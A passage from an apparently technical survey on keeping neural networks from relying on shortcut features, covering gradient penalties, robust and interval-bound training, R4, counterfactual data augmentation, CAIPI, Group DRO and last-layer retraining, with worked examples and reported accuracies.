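This can happen because the slope rises and falls abruptly between the two training values. Suppose instead that the slope can change by at most $B$ per unit of $s$. If the slope is zero at both ends, it can't exceed $B/2$ in the middle, and the output can't rise by more than $B/4$. With $B = 0.4$, adding the tag would change the output by at most 0.1.

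A developer usually can't set such a limit for the tag alone, because the standard tool, a penalty on the size of all the network's weights, smooths the network's response to every feature. A small spot on a lung may need to change the diagnosis sharply, and a network smooth enough to ignore the tag may also fail to respond to the spot.

Heo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a three-layer network and points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was the restricted feature. With a gradient penalty but no weight penalty, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at the training points but curved overall, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. Adding a strong weight penalty straightened the boundary.

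Their Theorem 1 supports the argument with a Gaussian process, a model that treats the unknown function as random and here favours smooth functions. Each feature has a length scale $\theta$, roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially, and $r$ is the expected value of $1/\theta^2$. If the function has zero gradient in $x_2$ at every training point, then

$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\geq\; 2\delta r\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

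where $\Theta$ gives the order of growth and leaves out constants. The change grows with the shift $\delta$, and only a small $r$, which means a long length scale, keeps it down. Both features have the same prior, so smoothing the function in $x_2$ also smooths it in $x_1$.

The inequality is better read as a description of scaling than as a strict minimum, because its proof uses an approximation for small $\delta$ and the missing constants depend on the labels. For example, if every label were 0, the fitted function would be flat and the change would be 0. Heo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two-layer networks, where the possible change away from a training point grows with the squared size of the weights.

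### Training on the worst change

Their alternative restricts the predictions directly. The network has to give the right answer for each training example and also after the worst permitted change to its masked positions:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_j| \leq \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication position by position, so the change $\epsilon$ affects only positions that the mask $m_n$ marks. The constant $\kappa$ limits the change at each position, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The idea comes from adversarial training, which protects networks against small malicious changes anywhere in the input.

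Finding the exact maximum is intractable for most deep networks, so Heo and colleagues tested three approximations. One of them, Avg-Ex, averages the loss over random changes to the masked positions. This is simple, but the worst change may be very different from a typical one.

PGD-Ex searches for the worst change by projected gradient descent. It follows the gradient of the loss uphill, usually for seven steps, and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. The search can miss the worst change. In the tag example, the gradient would be zero at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, so a search that began at either point would never move, though one that began at a random point might.

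IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer have centre $c$ and radius $r$, its outputs have centre $Wc + b$ and radius $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For the tag network with $s$ anywhere from 0 to 1, the first hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.75 and the second between 0 and 0.25. The calculated output range is therefore −0.5 to 1.5, which contains the true range of 0 to 1 but is twice as wide.

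Training then uses the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible scores for the others. If the right class still has the highest score, no permitted change to the masked part of that example can alter the prediction. On the points in the plane, IBP-Ex produced a nearly vertical boundary without any weight penalty.

Theorem 2 in Heo and colleagues explains why. Let $C$ be the greatest distance, measured along the restricted feature, from any input to the nearest one on which training has made the loss small. For the same kind of Gaussian process, the theorem gives

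$$|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \leq 2C\,r\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance from the training points along $x_2$ and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. More effective robust training reduces $C$, so the developer can lower the bound without reducing $r$ and smoothing the whole function.

### Many copies of the same shortcut

Robust training becomes harder when the restricted region is large. In Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues, $D$ restricted inputs each equal the label $y$ exactly, and one core feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Avg-Ex adds noise with variance 1 to every restricted input. The best linear estimate weights each input by the inverse of its noise variance, which is 1 for a restricted input and $K$ for the core feature. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives

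$$w_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{1}{D + K}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D + K}$$

With $K = 10$, the core feature's weight is 10/20, or 0.5, when there are 10 restricted inputs, and 10/1,000, or 0.01, when there are 990. Noise makes any one restricted input unreliable, but the average of 990 noisy copies has a noise variance of 1/990, compared with 1/10 for the core feature.

Heo and colleagues use this result to explain why adding a gradient penalty to robust training helped so much in their experiments. But in a linear model, noise with variance 1 adds $\sum_d w_d^2$ to the expected squared error, and this term is the gradient penalty with $\lambda = 1$, so the penalty has the same weakness as the noise. To keep the core weight at 0.5, either method would need to be 99 times as strong with 990 shortcuts as with 10.

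A search for the worst change avoids this particular problem because it can move all 990 inputs in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel. With a weight of 0.001 on each input, the prediction shifts by $0.99\kappa$. The search is easy in a linear model but may fail in a deep network with many restricted inputs, which is the broader concern that Heo and colleagues raise.

### Decoys, skin lesions and leaves

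One test of the methods used a version of Decoy MNIST in which a randomly chosen half of each image showed a digit and the other half showed a simple coloured decoy. The decoy revealed the label in the training images but matched a different digit in the test images. Accuracy on the worst-scoring digit was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with PGD-Ex and 47.6% with IBP-Ex. Combining the gradient penalty with PGD-Ex raised it to 95.8%, and with IBP-Ex to 95.0%.

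The networks' gradients may explain why the combination worked. With the gradient penalty alone, the median gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had suppressed both. With IBP-Ex, the decoy's gradient was much larger, at 6.7, but only about a twentieth of the digit's.

Their skin-lesion dataset, ISIC, has 2,282 images of cancerous lesions and 19,372 of non-cancerous ones, half of which include the coloured patch that the masks cover. Accuracy in each group shows a cost that the average hides:

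| Training | Cancerous | Non-cancerous, no patch | Non-cancerous, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 55.9% | 96.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 63.2% | 67.1% | 99.0% |
| PGD-Ex | 71.7% | 65.4% | 99.0% |
| IBP-Ex | 67.7% | 68.4% | 98.5% |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 70.4% | 69.6% | 98.8% |

Every restricted network did better than the ordinary one on non-cancerous lesions without a patch, but missed more cancers. A clinic might not accept that trade-off, and would at least want to adjust the threshold for calling a lesion cancerous.

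Heo and colleagues also replaced the patches with an average colour that resembled the surrounding skin. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex, so both networks evidently still used the patch. IBP-Ex seems to have used it less, but the standard deviations after replacement were about 17 percentage points over three runs, so the comparison is uncertain.

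The task in the Plant dataset is to classify a leaf as healthy or as having fungal leaf spot. Networks with ordinary training use the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the masks cover the background. Heo and colleagues tested on images with the background replaced by an average colour. Accuracy on the worse class was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty, 78.5% with PGD-Ex and 80.1% with IBP-Ex combined with the penalty. The penalised network's heatmaps stayed on the leaf but covered only a small part of it, which Heo and colleagues attribute to excessive smoothing.

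### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

A developer can also keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a whole neighbourhood. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, call this R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". For each example, the loss is

$$\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \leq \varepsilon} \big\lVert m_n \odot \nabla_x f(x_n + m_n \odot \xi)\big\rVert$$

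The second term is the largest masked gradient found within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the example when only masked features are changed. In the tag example, a neighbourhood that runs from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ includes the slope of 2, so the penalty is no longer zero.

A bound on this gradient also bounds influence. Let $x$ and $x'$ differ only in masked features, and suppose the masked gradient is at most $\delta^*$ all along the line between them. The change in output is the sum of the gradients along the line:

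$$f(x') - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x + t(x' - x)\big)^\top (x' - x)\,dt$$

so, as in the mean value theorem,

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \leq \delta^* \lVert x' - x\rVert$$

In the tag example, the bound is 2 × 1 = 2, and the actual change is 1. If no class score can change by more than 2, the prediction stays the same wherever the winning class leads by more than 4.

Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, $\delta^*\varepsilon(1 + \varepsilon/2)$, from a Taylor expansion. Their argument assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which isn't true in general. For example, the function $\sin(1000x)/1000$ never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches 1,000. Their bound still holds because it is larger than the one above, which doesn't depend on second derivatives.

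The three variants of R4 estimate the maximum differently:

- Rand-R4 samples points from the neighbourhood and keeps the worst.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst point by projected gradient descent.
- Cert-R4 uses intervals to calculate an upper bound.

Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 can miss the true maximum, so only Cert-R4 provides a guarantee. The guarantee covers the neighbourhood of the example for which the developer calculated it, so a new film needs its own calculation and mask.

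The formulas that Ghitu and colleagues give for the variants measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training point, whereas the loss above measures how large the gradient is. Penalizing this movement alone would not restrict a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere, even if the model relies entirely on the shortcut. The penalty limits the masked gradient only when combined with another penalty at the training point.

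Cert-R4 calculates its intervals using the method from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022). The method first calculates the range of each unit's input, which shows whether the unit must be on, must be off or could be either. It then passes ranges backwards through the network to bound the gradient. In the tag example, each hidden unit could be on or off, so the first contributes a slope between 0 and 2 and the second a slope between −2 and 0. Adding these gives a range of −2 to 2 for the gradient. The true gradient is never negative, because the second unit is on only when the first is too.

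### How well R4 works

Ghitu and colleagues report these accuracies on the worst-scoring group, with standard deviations:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
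| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Cert-R4 had a clear advantage on Decoy MNIST. On ISIC, it did about as well as the older combination, and Rand-R4 had the highest average. But Rand-R4 was the weakest of the three variants on Plant, where its results varied so much between runs that a developer who trained only one network with it could easily get a bad one.

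These Decoy MNIST scores aren't comparable with those of Heo and colleagues. Ghitu and colleagues used the original corner squares, but Heo and colleagues made the decoy fill half the image because every method did well on the original. The gradient penalty scored 85.4% in one paper and 46.2% in the other, which reflects this difference. Cert-R4's score of 94.7% is therefore not evidence that it is worse than the combination that scored 95.8%.

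Cert-R4's guarantees also varied in strength. The average width of the interval for masked gradients was 0.93 on Decoy MNIST but 89 on Plant. An interval that wide includes gradients with a magnitude of 44 or more, so a change of 0.1 in the background could move the output by more than 4 without violating the bound. The main reason to use Cert-R4 on Plant is therefore its accuracy.

Ghitu and colleagues also tested R4 on film reviews. They put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted the two words at random in the test reviews. Words can't change by small amounts, so this version of Adv-R4 swaps each restricted word for whichever word on a list produces the largest gradient. Accuracy on the worse class was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% (standard deviation 19.7) with the gradient penalty and 83.0%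 (standard deviation 12.3) with Adv-R4.

### Missing and inaccurate masks

Drawing masks takes work, so the number a method needs matters. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 kept its accuracy as Ghitu and colleagues removed masks, and lost it only when no masks remained. The accuracy of the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex declined quickly.

However, in the final comparison Ghitu and colleagues also reduced the weight penalty in proportion to the share of images with masks, so the decline of the older methods reflects weaker smoothing as well as fewer masks. They suspected that the penalty was responsible for much of the resistance to shortcuts. In an earlier run with a fixed penalty, the accuracy of the methods that used one barely changed, whatever share of images had masks. This earlier result supports the argument that gradient penalties depend on smoothing, and suggests that published gains from masks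 may come partly from weight penalties.

They also corrupted the masks in four ways. Enlarging them reduced accuracy the most, since the larger masks also covered core features. Shifting them slightly or placing them elsewhere also reduced accuracy, especially when the masks were large. Shrinking them had little effect, which is surprising because the uncovered edge of a decoy square still reveals the label. These results favour drawing masks tightly, although masks that are too small might do more harm when the shortcut has more detail than a plain square.

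### Cost and network size

Heo and colleagues found that training on ISIC took 2.3 times as long as usual with the gradient penalty, 2.2 times with IBP-Ex and 4.9 times with PGD-Ex. Adding the gradient penalty raised IBP-Ex to 3.5 times and PGD-Ex to 7.0. IBP-Ex is faster than PGD-Ex because it replaces a repeated search with one interval calculation. Ghitu and colleagues report that bounding gradients as well takes at most four times as much computation as a normal forward and backward pass.

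Interval bounds become looser with depth. For example, a linear layer might turn two values $a$ and $b$ into $a + b$ and $a - b$. Two such layers in a row return $2a$ and $2b$, so if each input can vary by 1, each output can vary by 2. Interval propagation doesn't account for the cancellation and gives 4. After ten layers, the true variation is 32, but interval propagation gives 1,024.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that for linear networks with random initial weights, the ratio of the true range to the calculated range falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also shows that interval widths compound multiplicatively from layer to layer. Training on the intervals makes them tighter, but Mao and colleagues find that it does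 this by strongly constraining the weights, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Interval methods can therefore have some of the same drawbacks as smoothing.

Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers, although they used it on some with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Cert-R4 ran on a Plant network of the same depth, which had about 177 million weights in a single layer, so the number of weights is less of an obstacle than the number of layers. But accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, so a developer who changes the network may have to tune it again. Wicker and colleagues could not get useful gradient bounds for VGG16, a 16-layer image network, and their method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, both common layers.

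For larger networks, the practical choices are sampling and gradient search. Ghitu and colleagues used Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 with the language model BERT and with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, but reported no Cert-R4 results for either. They tested ResNet-18 on six classes from Salient ImageNet. Their score, which has a maximum of 100, rises as a model becomes more sensitive to noise in core regions than in spurious ones. Ordinary training scored 48.5, the gradient penalty 51.6, Rand-R4 62.4 and Adv-R4 68.5.

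## Changing the training data so that the feature stops predicting the label

With attribution penalties and robust training, the restricted feature still predicts the label, so the network still gains accuracy by using it. A supervisor can instead add examples in which the feature and the label disagree, or give more weight to those already in the training set, and then train the model as usual.

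### Labelling redrawn examples

Sen and colleagues call their version of this idea counterfactual active learning. It repeats five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the current data and measure the influence of each feature with auQII.
2. Show the influences to an auditor, who picks a suspicious feature, such as age.
3. Take $k$ examples and redraw that feature in each one.
4. Ask a labeller for the right answer to each altered example.
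5. Add the labelled examples to the training data and retrain.

The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the influences settle. Its justification is Theorem 2, which concerns two predictors $h$ and $h'$. If they disagree on at most a share $\epsilon_1$ of real examples and at most a share $\epsilon_2$ of examples with feature $f$ redrawn, then

$$|\iota_f(h) - \iota_f(h')| \leq \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

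For yes-or-no decisions, if a redraw changes the decision of $h$ but not that of $h'$, the two must disagree either before or after the redraw.

In the credit example, the income rule and the age rule give different labels to 5% of real applicants. When age is redrawn at random, it matches income only half the time, so the rules give different labels to 50% of redrawn applicants. The bound is therefore 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and the actual gap in the influence of age is 0.5. Ordinary training data can reduce only the first term. The redrawn examples reduce the second, provided that $h'$ is the labeller and the model learns to match its labels.

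The algorithm therefore moves each feature's influence on the model towards its influence on the labeller, which may not be zero. A loan officer who judges the altered files partly by age will train the model to use age too. Sen and colleagues intend this, since the new labels may show that the auditor's suspicion was unfounded. In the credit example, applicants whose age and income conflict repay half the time, so if the labels recorded repayment, all four rules would still fit equally well. The lender would need a labeller who judged by income alone.

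Sen and colleagues tested the algorithm on census data (predicting income from 13 features), a youth survey (predicting arrests from six) and Lending Club loans (predicting losses from 19). They trained a model on each full dataset to serve as the labeller. They then removed a randomly chosen region of the data, which created artificial correlations, and trained a second model on a sample of the rest. Each run added 200 examples per round for 20 rounds, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

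The second model's influences converged towards the labeller's. They usually converged faster when the auditor picked the feature with the largest gap than when it picked at random, though the two methods did about equally well on the small arrests dataset. Adding 200 ordinary examples per round from the biased data barely changed the influences. The redrawn examples improved accuracy on the full data without reducing it on the biased data. Logistic regression, decision trees and random forests all showed the same trend.

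These tests made both human jobs easy, because the auditor could see what truly influenced the labeller, and the labeller was a model, which returns an answer for any input. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that labelling examples far from the real population may require real experiments. A lender might have to find an unusual applicant, make the loan and wait to see whether it is repaid. The lender could not do this for a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment, because no such applicant exists.

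### Copying an example and altering the marked part

If the supervisor already knows that a feature should not matter, she can change it in a training example without relabelling the example, because the old label should still be correct. CAIPI, the interactive algorithm mentioned earlier, relies on this. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) generates CAIPI's explanations with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. When a user marks part of the explanation of a correct prediction as irrelevant, CAIPI adds several copies of the example with that part altered and the label unchanged.

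The altered part can take a random value, a fixed alternative, or the value from another example of the same class. The same-class option would not work for the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, because every training image of a given digit has a square of the same shade.

The linear example from the discussion of attribution penalties shows how many copies are enough. The shortcut there equals the label in training, and the core feature is the label plus noise of equal variance. Suppose the supervisor adds $m$ copies of each example, with a random shortcut value in each. The correlation between the shortcut and the label falls from 1 to $\rho = 1/(m+1)$, and least squares gives

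$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{\rho}{2-\rho^2}$$

| Copies per example | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Error with a random shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.484 | 0.129 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.085 | 0.507 |

The first altered copy accounts for most of the reduction in the shortcut weight. The weight never reaches zero because the originals stay in the training set with the shortcut intact. Training on the altered copies alone would reduce it to zero.

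Teso and Kersting found a similar pattern with a version of Fashion-MNIST that had squares like those in Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy rose from 48.2% without corrections to 82.1% with one copy of each image, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 85.3%. Copying works with any type of model and needs no second differentiation, but five copies make the training set six times as large. As in most such tests, the corrections came from exact masks rather than from people.

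The model must also be capable of learning the rule that remains. Teso and Kersting tested corrections on the small colour images that Ross and colleagues had classified by either the corners or the top row. The corrections hardly affected a linear support vector machine (SVM) that spread its weight over many features, but they clearly moved a version that favoured a few features towards whichever rule Teso and Kersting had chosen.

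Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, object that CAIPI accepts only "destructive" feedback, meaning that a user can tell the model what to stop using but not what to use. They also warn that deleting single words produces unrealistic documents, which might cause errors on real ones. Their alternative generates new training documents from a statistical model of the topics in the collection, so that words that usually occur together still do. They report that it clearly outperforms CAIPI in the early rounds of interaction.

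### CAIPI and the gradient penalty in 2026

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two. They labelled 1,830 photographs of single people as male or female and used outlines of the people as simulated feedback. CAIPI added copies of the photographs with the colours outside the outline changed. The methods received feedback on five images at a time, chosen because the model was either uncertain about them or classified them confidently and correctly.

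This selection from their 22 settings includes the most accurate one for each method and the CAIPI setting with the best heatmaps. Heatmap overlap is the Dice score between the heatmap and the person:

| Training | Images chosen | Heatmap overlap | Attribution on background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | none | 0.316 | 74% | 74.58% |
| CAIPI, one copy | uncertain | 0.343 | 70% | 75.42% |
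| CAIPI, five copies | confident | 0.502 | 58% | 66.10% |
| Gradient penalty | confident | 0.356 | 64% | 72.35% |
| Both, one copy | confident | 0.463 | 54% | 74.85% |

Satriani and colleagues conclude that CAIPI and the combination direct the model to the person better than the penalty does. The heatmaps support this, but the setting with the best overlap lost 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. CAIPI's gain of 0.84 points is about two of the 257 test images and is the best result from many settings, so it could easily be chance. With five copies of confident images, the share of mistakes that involved women fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, a difference of one or two mistakes.

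Satriani and colleagues did not test the models on images of people against different backgrounds, so the study shows little about how the models behave when the background changes. CAIPI's copies may have kept much of the background's information, because a kitchen with strange colours is still recognisably a kitchen. The outlines also included clothing, so the masks marked it as relevant and neither method could discourage the model from using it.

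Images the model classified confidently usually led to better heatmaps than images it was uncertain about. This is relevant to how such a system should be run, and it fits the earlier concern that a model may be most confident when a shortcut is present.

### Editing text to reverse the label

A supervisor can also change the core feature and the label to match while leaving everything else alone, which is the opposite of CAIPI. Each unchanged feature then appears once with each label and stops predicting either. The supervisor doesn't need to know what the shortcuts are.

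Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers $0.65 per review to edit 2,500 film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones became positive. Workers were told to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. An edit took about five minutes. A worker might replace "fascinating" with "predictable", put quotation marks around a compliment, or change a rating from eight stars to three.

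They then trained several classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews for an SVM that uses word frequencies and for BERT:

| Training reviews | SVM, original / revised | BERT, original / revised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% / 91.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
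| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Editors had no reason to change those words, so they appeared equally often with both labels in the combined original and edited reviews, and an SVM trained on the combined set no longer gave them weight. Models trained on the combined set scored one or two points lower on original reviews than models trained on the same number of original reviews alone, but they were more accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts. On Amazon, for example, BERT's accuracy was 85.1% with combined training and 80.0% with original reviews alone.

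Editing reviews can introduce new shortcuts. BERT distinguished revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Editing also reverses the old correlations, so if most original horror reviews are negative, most revised ones are positive. A flexible model that detects edited text could therefore learn to treat "horror" as negative in originals and positive in revisions, and still rely on genre. The tests on other sources are better evidence against this than the combined model's score on revised reviews.

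Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identify a more general problem. An edit also makes every core feature it leaves unchanged look irrelevant. Their task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "the two children are eating" follows from a photo caption about two children eating pizza. An editor might create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, so the pair teaches the model to ignore numbers, even though changing "two" to "three" would also contradict the caption.

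They work this out for a linear model in which the core features have average values $y\mu_r$ and only a subset of them, with averages $y\mu_{r1}$, changes in the edits. With variances of 1 and $\lVert\mu_r\rVert = \lVert\mu_s\rVert = 1$, where $\mu_s$ describes the shortcuts, editing does more harm than good if

$$\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77$$

Harm here means that the edits move the model's predictions further, in squared distance, from those of the ideal model that uses only core features. By this measure, the edits have to cover about three-quarters of the core signal before they help.

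Joshi and He found the same effect in the language model RoBERTa. They sorted existing edits by type and trained each model on 1,400 examples. A model trained on pairs that differed by inserted words scored 79.3% on new pairs of that kind. On pairs that differed by a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same number of unedited examples.

The edits also strengthened a known shortcut. Crowd workers often write contradictions by adding "no" or "not", and the editors did so even more often. On examples that contain such a word but are not contradictions, models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on unedited data. On text from new sources, edited data was better than unedited data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. More edits of the same kind are therefore unlikely to help much, and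 Joshi and He recommend asking for more varied edits.

Language models can now write the edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used one to alter film reviews, and in most tests, training on these reviews improved accuracy on text from other sources more than training on the crowd workers' edits did. The crowd workers' edits still helped more on tests made up of human edits, which may be because the training and test edits shared a style.

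### Replacing and removing backgrounds

For images, the equivalent edit is to cut out the object and paste it onto another background. Waterbirds, a standard test, combines photographs of land birds and water birds with pictures of land and water. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same network on several versions of it. Each cell gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group:

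| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Randomising the backgrounds worked well, but removing them hardly helped on ordinary photographs. A network trained only on grey backgrounds never has to learn to ignore a real one, such as a lake. It did very well when the test images were also on grey, so a supervisor who trains on foregrounds alone could also remove the background from every new image, which requires a reliable outline of the object in each one. Foreground-only training has done better elsewhere, and the results of a four-part evaluation from 2026, covered later, favour it.

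A blank area can also be informative. Kirichenko and colleagues discuss images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. Replacing the digit with black doesn't remove its influence, because a network may treat an empty area as a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. Blacking out a hospital tag could similarly make a film look like one from a hospital that doesn't use tags.

### Giving rare groups more weight

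Many datasets already contain examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree, but too few to affect training. In the usual version of Waterbirds, the two groups in which bird and background match have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and the other two have 184 and 56. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups.

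Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, trains for the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y) \mid G = g\right]$$

A rule that uses only the bird and misclassifies 10% of the examples in each group has an average error of 10%, compared with 5% for the background rule, so ordinary training selects the background rule. Group DRO selects the bird rule because its worst-group error is 10%, compared with 100% for the background rule.

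The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step, it measures the group's loss $L_g$, multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses $\eta = 0.01$ in its comparison. At that value, if one group's loss stays 2 above another's for 100 steps, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, but no masks or edits. A cruder method discards images at random until the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO.

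### Retraining only the last layer

The Waterbirds results also show that the network still learned about birds under ordinary training. Even when the background matched the bird in every training image, the network scored 94% on images of birds against a grey background. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem was mainly in the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction, because it gave too much weight to the background.

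Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the whole network in the usual way, then discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that encourages zero weights. DFR fits this layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averages the results, which uses more of the data. The balanced examples came from the validation data, and reusing the training images instead worked considerably worse.

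They compared the methods on Waterbirds and three other datasets: CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut), MultiNLI (language inference, with negation words) and CivilComments (toxic comments, with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women). Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
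| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO with far fewer group labels, though both lost some average accuracy. Once the network's features are available, DFR can fit a new last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor.

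Retraining a network's last layer can only reweight the features the network has already learned. Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture, and when shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary network classified 21.4% of images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on those images reached 81.4%.

### Why some examples must conflict

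Group methods fail if the shortcut always matches the label. The groups where the two conflict are then empty, and a rule that uses only the shortcut makes no mistakes in the remaining groups, so reweighting them cannot penalize it. The supervisor has to collect new examples where the shortcut and label conflict, or make them by editing.

Examples in which the feature conflicts with the label may come too late if they are found only after training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture, the core feature, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Fitting a new last layer on balanced data recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck, which are harder to recognise. When the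 digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, the network learned to recognise cars and trucks well enough for a new last layer to use what it had learned.

A handful of conflicting examples may not be enough either. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that a few images can't represent the variety within a group, however much weight they get, and that the problem grows with the number of shortcuts. If two independent shortcuts each match the class in 95% of images, only 0.25% of images conflict with both. Generated images are one way to fill such gaps. Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training set, as a plausible rival to the popular group methods, and note that earlier benchmarks had left it out.

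Someone also has to supply the group labels, though several methods try to infer them. One of these, EIIL, which *Peel, Don't Whack* includes, trains an ordinary model for one pass through the data, splits each class into two parts on which that model behaves as differently as possible, and runs Group DRO with those parts as the groups. But Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly all methods in this field use group labels to choose their settings, even those that train without them. For one such method, *Peel, Don't Whack* reports results both at the end of training and at a stopping point chosen with group labels, so readers can see how much the labels contributed.

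*BiasFlow* (2026) adds that high worst-group accuracy does not show that a network's earlier layers have become insensitive to the shortcut. DFR leaves those layers unchanged, so if another team later fits a new last layer to the same network on ordinary hospital data, that layer will be able to use the hospital tag again.

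## Restricting a concept inside the network

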